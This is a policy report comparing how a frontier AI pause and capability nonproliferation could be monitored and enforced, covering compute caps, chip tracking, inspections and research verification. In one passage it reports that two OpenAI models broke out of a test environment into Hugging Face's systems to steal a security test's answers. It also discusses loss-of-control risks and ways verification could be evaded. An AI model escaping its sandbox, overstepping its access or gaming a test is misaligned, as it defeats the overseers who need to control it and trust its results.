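# Enforcing a pause on frontier AI compared with preventing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

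## What a pause and a nonproliferation regime each forbid

Most proposals for restraining artificial intelligence take one of two forms. A frontier pause stops or slows the development of AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Capability nonproliferation lets development continue but tries to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, from spreading beyond a set of trusted holders. How enforceable either is depends a good deal on exactly what it forbids and whom it binds.

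### Training, weights and open release

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In training, an automated program works through very large amounts of data and adjusts a long list of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt. A finished model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

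Training takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Running a trained model, called inference, uses similar chips, but a single answer takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

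A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with its most advanced models, or it can let anyone download them. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, and its developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Capabilities can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

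Any rule about these activities raises two separate problems: verification, which is checking that other parties comply, and enforcement, which is preventing, stopping or punishing violations. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, parties verify compliance by locating AI chips, inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers. They enforce it through measures ranging from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to disrupting a violator's AI project. If a country openly announces a forbidden project, the other parties don't need to detect the violation, but they still have to decide how to respond.

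### What a pause forbids

The simplest pause is a full halt on training new frontier models. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer "hardwired pause", described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Some proposals set conditions for lifting the ban instead of an end date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) until there is strong public support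 and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

None of this means switching off the systems people already use. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and the public could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

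Scher and colleagues would define the halt by a cap on training compute. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require neither for smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap is strict enough to ban a repeat of that run. They set it this low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, and progress could continue through algorithms if only compute were capped.

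Other proposals target automated AI research, specifically recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* in the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is shorter, at 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that this figure left him "very nearly" speechless.

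A conditional pause takes effect only after some trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on the idea, proposes that developers stop certain work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AI labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei's essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a kind of conditional pause in which regulators could block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to compute caps. He would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and gives no values for them himself.

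So depending on the version of the pause, a violation may be a training run over the limit, a stock of chips outside monitored buildings, work on a banned algorithm, or the use of a new model for research during a waiting period. The likely violators are much the same across versions, namely the companies and governments with the money, hardware and staff to work at the frontier. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by the researchers behind the hardwired pause, going significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would add many smaller developers, who can train at that scale, and a ban on research would add individual scientists.

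Most advocates of a pause worry about losing control of an AI system that has aims its makers did not intend and is capable enough to escape human correction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the basic argument in an essay on restraint. Making AI safe takes time, and developers fail if at some stage they don't have enough time to make sure that the next generation will not destroy humanity. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research. But the bluntest pause, a shutdown of nearly everything, could prevent some of the research it was meant to allow time for.

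### What nonproliferation forbids

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for nonproliferation. It proposes keeping AI that can serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by controlling chips, model weights and what models will help users do. The proposal is modeled on the long effort to keep fissile material and chemical precursors from the same actors.

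Nonproliferation is mostly meant to prevent misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and an AI model might make up for much of that lack in a similar group if it could guide them through designing a pathogen, obtaining materials and spreading the result. They would restrict only technologies that favour the attacker and can cause catastrophic harm, not every technology with a military use. They put AI for bioweapons and for attacks on power grids and water systems in the restricted group.

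Under a nonproliferation regime, building a very capable model can be legal, but letting a dangerous capability spread, or acquiring one, is not. A company breaks the rule if it publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. So does an employee who copies the weights, a spy who steals them, or a customer who gets past the model's safeguards. A group that trains or distils its own model to the forbidden level also breaks the rule, though it may never have dealt with a frontier developer. These potential violators are far more varied than those a pause has to deal with, and many are hard to identify in advance.

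The harms that the two policies address overlap somewhat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one person who deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards could cause a loss of control, so limits on access also address that danger. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse, because terrorists cannot use models that nobody has built.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

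In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws a distinction that is useful for comparing a pause with a nonproliferation regime. A policy with a frontier target applies to whatever systems are the most advanced at the time. Chip export controls are an example when their purpose is to limit how many players can build the large computing clusters that frontier training requires. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to one level of ability, however little it costs to reach. Toner's example is the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage.

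Training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, while matching any given earlier model gets cheaper. Regulators who target the frontier can therefore keep watching the few largest projects, but those who target a fixed capability face a growing number of people who can reach the forbidden level. Toner concludes that indefinite nonproliferation would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom, and that society should use the delay before a capability spreads to build defences. She says this argument does not cover AI takeover, where she is much less confident in adaptation.

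When a pause begins, it is roughly accurate to say that it targets the frontier while nonproliferation targets a fixed level of capability. But if the pause forbids anything more capable than the best model of 2026, its limit stays at that level for as long as the rule lasts, and exceeding it gets cheaper if research continues. A long pause may therefore come to resemble a fixed-capability policy, though with a limit much higher and more expensive to reach than those in most misuse rules. Much of the case that a pause is easier to enforce than nonproliferation depends on how quickly this happens.

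### Why the choice depends on alignment

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. If it proves too hard to solve before very capable systems arrive, a trustworthy holder is little safer than an untrustworthy one, because neither can control the system. Guarding the weights would protect against theft but not against this loss of control, which is the main danger. Scher and colleagues hold this view, which is why they call a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover.

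If developers can make advanced AI systems obey whoever has them, it matters more who has them. A terrorist is more dangerous with an obedient model than with an unreliable one. In that case, rules about access address the danger directly, while a pause seems to sacrifice a lot to reduce it.

The argument between Amodei and his critics in late 2026 is largely about this point. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. They also disagree about China and feasibility, but someone who shared Lifland's view of how hard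 the technical problem is would find Amodei's waiting periods far too short.

Even if alignment were solved, there would still be some reasons to prefer a pause to nonproliferation. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would still want years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Nonproliferation could make the concentration of power worse, because it leaves the strongest systems with a small number of approved holders. A pause could also concentrate power. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that many versions of it would centralise control over AI.

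### Combining the two

A pause leaves existing models in use, so it does not by itself address dangerous capabilities they already have. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to stop early. Once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophe just by being run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. If that point has already passed for some kinds of cyberattack or biological assistance, governments need both controls now.

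The treaty includes both a pause and nonproliferation measures. Members verify one another's compliance with the pause. They also apply export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly against countries outside the treaty, to keep those countries from acquiring the means to break the pause.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from nonproliferation but also expect limits on the great powers themselves. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Instead, they expect the great powers to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They say the result may be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which would be a kind of pause enforced by the threat of sabotage rather than by a treaty. The label "nonproliferation"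 can also suggest stricter limits than its users intend. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, mean something modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two.

### The July 2026 letter

Much of this was theoretical until the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support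 an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories want the ability to slow AI development, but they do not ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. An international slowdown would be harder, and that is what the signatories want help with.

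Governments are already improvising controls on access to AI models while the industry asks for the means to apply a pause. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar.

Five measures serve to compare them from here on:

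- Monitoring: what inspectors would have to watch, and how far into ordinary life the watching would reach.
- Detectability: how likely they are to find a hidden violation early enough to stop it before it has its effect, which arms-control specialists call timely detection.
- Number of actors: how many companies, states or individuals must comply for the restraint to work.
- Response: what anyone can do about a violator, and whether the damage is reversible.
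- Duration: how long the restraint must hold, and whether it gets harder to maintain.

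## How a pause on frontier training would be monitored

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit AI capabilities directly, but their draft treaty limits computing power because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it. Computing power is also fairly easy to monitor, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity.

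The simplest way to monitor a pause would be to have companies report their own training runs. Rules in the EU, the US and China already require some self-reporting, but the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The draft treaty contains the most detailed plan for that oversight.

### Finding and gathering the chips

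The treaty covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are connected by fast network links.

Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and enter it in a register submitted to the treaty's technical body, which coordinates inspections. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that owners could not write chips off as scrap and repair them in secret.

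Chip owners would keep their property. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

To find the chips, governments would start with mandatory reporting and check the reports against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellite images and electricity data would help them find the largest sites. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

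Small clusters don't show up in satellite images, so governments would depend on sales records, offers to buy chips, informers and sting operations to find them. Sales records have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sting operations are little use when a government is itself hiding the cluster.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's growing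 domestic chip industry complicates this monitoring.

### The arithmetic behind the 16-chip limit

The treaty's limits on chips and on training complement each other. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that the treaty uses as its standard, so sixteen can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If the sixteen achieved 40 percent of their maximum, or 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

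Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a violator: the chips use an 8-bit format, which doubles their speed, and run at 50 percent of their maximum speed. The same 16 chips then need 7.3 days to reach the monitored range and two years to reach the ban threshold. These figures are better for judging the treaty because it counts 8-bit operations in full. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unmonitored cluster could reach the monitored range within weeks but would need two years or more to complete a banned run.

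A third limit is harder to enforce. The treaty bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before it took effect. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Under the treaty proposal's assumptions, 16 H100s would pass the 10^23 limit in about 73 days. So a person with half a million dollars' worth of hardware could illegally upgrade an open-weight model without owning a cluster large enough to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the monitoring cutoff might have to drop to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed.

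Larger clusters reach the limits much faster. Under the same assumptions, the table compares how long a cluster would need for a banned run with the date by which Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered the cluster.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
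| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspections are scheduled according to how quickly each site could complete a banned training run. If the owner of 1,000 chips began a run on the day the treaty took effect, inspectors should arrive shortly before it finished. The largest sites could complete a run in an afternoon, so they would need continuous monitoring from the first day instead of occasional visits.

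The table also shows that the 120-day deadline is probably too short for the smallest clusters, which would take two years by the paper's own estimate. All these times depend on the assumption that a dangerous model will keep needing about as much computation as it does now.

### Watching what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors have to tell the running of existing models, which stays legal, from forbidden training.

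Anyone who wanted to train a model in the monitored range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. Each country could therefore block training runs in this range in the other. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

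For other work, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the work the operator said the chips had done. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which makes the system much stricter than ordinary regulation. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to military and intelligence sites and more automated monitoring there, though they admit that other countries may find this unfair.

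A comparatively simple technique is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from users but not the data that large-scale training requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code. The draft treaty's much stricter cap would require smaller groups, because by the arithmetic above, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months.

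The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could face at most 20 a year. Each challenge inspection would need the unanimous approval of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the provision is modelled, gives countries no right of refusal. The draft partly compensates for the veto by having the US and China each run their own verification effort with their intelligence agencies.

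### Six layers of verification

Inspectors also need a way to check whether a data centre has falsified its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, addresses this problem. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its methods are not designed for the small clusters that the draft treaty tries to cover.

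One proposal divides monitoring into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. It then describes six "layers", or largely independent sources of evidence.

| Layer | What it observes | What was ready in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chip makes of its own activity | Some versions are common, but they are not secure enough against a state, and old chips may need replacing |
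| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but taps and analysis methods need development |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but sensors and tests against faked records need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Ready, though they depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
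| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Ready, though they depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Already in use, though other countries have trouble checking the findings |

In the sensor layer, for example, the hardware methods would start with a data centre declaring everything its chips did over some period. Inspectors would rerun parts of that work on computers they trust, to confirm that it was real and used as much computation as the operator claimed. They would then use power readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, too little computation is left over for a secret training run. This is reliable only if both sides have a computing cluster they agree is secure, and inspectors have ways to recognise code written to fool the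 check.

Baker and colleagues think any one layer could be enough to verify compliance if states fully built it. But they expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until substantial research and testing has been done. Meanwhile, verification would rest mainly on the three layers that depend on people, which are not fully independent of each other. A small project staffed by loyal people could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would make the work of intelligence agencies harder.

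Engineers are working on simpler designs for monitoring. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that record a cluster's activity in a form its operator cannot later change. Inspectors would check a random sample of the records on computers with no outside connection. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar system, which combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Engineers still have to build and test the equipment for both.

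### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue that governments don't have to wait for any of this. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors from the US and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would see about as much as the company's own head of information security but could not change anything.

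Much of the necessary monitoring reportedly already exists. AI companies log experiments and the computing jobs that staff submit, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. A company could give inspectors read-only access to these systems, and the inspectors could use AI models to search the records for possible violations.

The main advantage of this approach is that it can enforce rules that chip monitoring cannot. An inspector with a power meter may be able to tell that a data centre is running a model, but not that the model is designing its successor. An inspector who can read the work logs is much more likely to notice. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could audit the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs by themselves. Inspectors could also see which abilities a company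 was trying to improve through further training, and allow work on safety or medicine while forbidding other kinds.

Scher and Thiergart had already written in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. Choussat and Khoja apply this idea to entire companies. Their claim that a slowdown needs no new technology is convincing for companies that the inspectors know about, but less convincing for secret projects. To detect those, they rely on chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data, much as the draft treaty does. Their approach also requires both governments to grant more access than either has offered.

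Amodei's September 2026 proposal would also embed outsiders in AI companies, but these third-party evaluators would not have to come from a rival state. A close precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Embedding evaluators requires access and qualified people more than new equipment, so a government or a willing company could start soon. The evaluators would suit Amodei's waiting periods well, because they could see whether a company's researchers were using a new model too early. But the US and China are unlikely to trust reports from evaluators chosen by the other side, so without foreign participation this approach would mostly be useful for a domestic pause.

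Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, are more cautious than Choussat and Khoja. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they examine how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Resident inspectors seem to fit the first category, cryptographic checks the second, and equipment in chips and data centres the third. They judge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies.

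### The hardest thing to monitor is research

The draft treaty would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many small, unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 28 possible mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with such rules, from search warrants to automated code reviews. The basic difficulty is that research can require little computing capacity. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. That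 is less than half of what the draft treaty lets anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

A promising result in a small experiment often disappears in a large model, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need bigger tests. The largest clusters would be monitored, and inspectors could review the code of any training there for methods unknown when the treaty began. A violator whose secret research succeeded might therefore still be unable to use the results at scale. This safeguard fails if the violator also has a large hidden data centre.

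Inspectors can also monitor AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A government could feasibly track a population of this size. Inspectors would interview researchers and follow changes in their employment, and governments would offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher adds that governments could also pay whistleblowers large sums. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

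Banning the research would itself greatly reduce it, since most scientists and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends heavily on whether people expect violators to be caught.

Known AI companies would face closer checks, including resident auditors, advance review of research plans and monitoring software on work devices. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would keep the rest of the code confidential. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Simpler but weaker measures are available now. For example, a company could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a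 statement that no forbidden research was under way. Scher expects such statements to be useless against a highly competent violator.

Monitoring becomes harder if AI systems take over the research. Scher thinks they will probably do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few human experts. Interviews and whistleblowing, the methods that are ready to use, would be less effective because fewer people would be involved. Inspectors would instead have to check what existing models were working on. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so this check would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. One small advantage is that intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

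Monitoring research would also intrude on private life more than any other part of monitoring a pause. Hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, but tens of thousands of researchers could face interviews, searches or restrictions on what they publish. Some might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

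### Inspection and secrecy

Nearly every improvement in monitoring requires someone to reveal more. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have helped because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have given the inspecting side chances to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

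Inspecting AI data centres could reveal sensitive information because the same machines can serve customers, researchers and the military. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power in a crisis, which sites support national security work and how a leading company organises its training.

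Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make this worse, because AI tools that find violations also extract more secrets from the same data. A country also has to consider what a rival will be able to learn in five or ten years from data it hands over today.

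Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or tamper with hardware before it arrives. If a company's methods will soon reach its rivals anyway, letting inspectors see them does little additional harm.

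This is a reasonable answer about commercial secrets, but Daley is also worried about military secrets, which a country does not give up just because its AI companies are careless. Whole-lab inspection could also undermine nonproliferation. Scher recommends protecting AI companies' methods and data because a secret project without them has to start further behind, and inspection would show this material to employees of a foreign government. Even if some of it leaks today, an official right to read a company's code would probably spread it faster and more completely.

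Cryptography may reduce the conflict. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and show only the result. The other country can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. Daley wants every cooperative part of a monitoring system to have a similar property, which he calls "filterability", so that the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it a conjecture that this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state. No technique can settle how much remaining risk a government should accept, which is the question that divided the two sides in 1963.

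Governments could also begin with something less demanding than a pause. Daley's main example is an agreement under which the US and China would declare all training runs above a certain size and allow monitoring of them, while both continued to develop AI. This would give each side warning of the other's progress and test many of the methods a pause requires. He also recommends joint technical trials before negotiating positions become fixed. For nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of a treaty's verification system. Daley thinks trials for AI need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises that measure what each monitoring system detects, what sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

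## How the spread of a dangerous capability would be monitored

Inspectors enforcing a pause would mostly monitor chips, data centres and a limited number of companies. Under a nonproliferation regime, they would have to watch for the spread of a capability, which can happen in several ways, some without unusual hardware or a large training run. Private companies hold most of the records inspectors would need, and for some of these routes nobody keeps records.

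### Five ways a capability can spread

Open release is the most visible way for a dangerous capability to spread. The developer publishes the model's weights on a public website, so regulators can learn of the release almost at once, and the hosting company can count the downloads. Neither can see much of what happens to the copies after that. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that users can remove the safeguards, restore abilities that the developer took out, or add new ones.

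Theft of the weights leaves traces mainly in the developer's own records, such as logs of who opened the file and how much data left the network. Outsiders depend on the developer to notice and report the theft, unless an intelligence agency learns of it another way. The thief may be an employee authorized to open the file. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how officials in a rival country could pressure a researcher who goes home for a visit, and how some employees might leak weights because they believe everyone should have the technology.

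When a copier distills a model, the model's developer can see the questions the copier sends and the accounts that send them. It can't see the training that follows, which happens on someone else's chips, or any transcripts that the copier buys from third parties.

A group can also train its own model to the forbidden level. Inspectors would look for this with much the same methods as under a pause. Those methods work far better for large training runs than for small ones, so this training becomes harder to detect as reaching a given capability takes less compute.

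Finally, someone can misuse a model that never leaves its developer's servers. This is the most closely watched route because the developer can examine every request. But the user's intent is hard to determine, since a scientist developing a vaccine and one developing a weapon may ask many of the same questions.

### Three levers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to control these routes. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas. AI security, as it applies to misuse, means putting safeguards on models the public can use and checking who the users are.

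| Route | Compute security | Information security | AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Limits how many copies a group can run | Main lever, through rules against publishing | No lasting effect, since users can remove safeguards |
| Theft of weights | Limits how many copies a thief can run | Main lever | No lasting effect, for the same reason |
| Distillation | Limits the training of the copy | Little effect, since no file leaves the company | Partial, through checks on accounts and usage |
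| Independent re-creation | Main lever, mostly for large training runs | Partial, by keeping methods secret | None |
| Misuse of a hosted model | None | Partial, by protecting customers' login details | Main lever |

Safeguards designed to detect dangerous requests are poorly suited to catching distillation, because most known distillation campaigns have used requests for help with coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

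### Tracking chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had taken old chips out of service.

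The chips could also report their own locations. A chip can estimate its position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. An update to the firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could make a chip shut down if it crossed a forbidden border or if its owner failed to renew its permission to operate. Hendrycks and colleagues say these features would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but would not be perfectly secure.

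The United States already tries to keep its most advanced chips out of China, with limited success. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying the diversion happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

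One of the largest known smuggling cases involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president and two others linked to the company. According to the indictment, as summarised in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, which says it is cooperating. One man pleaded guilty in November, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

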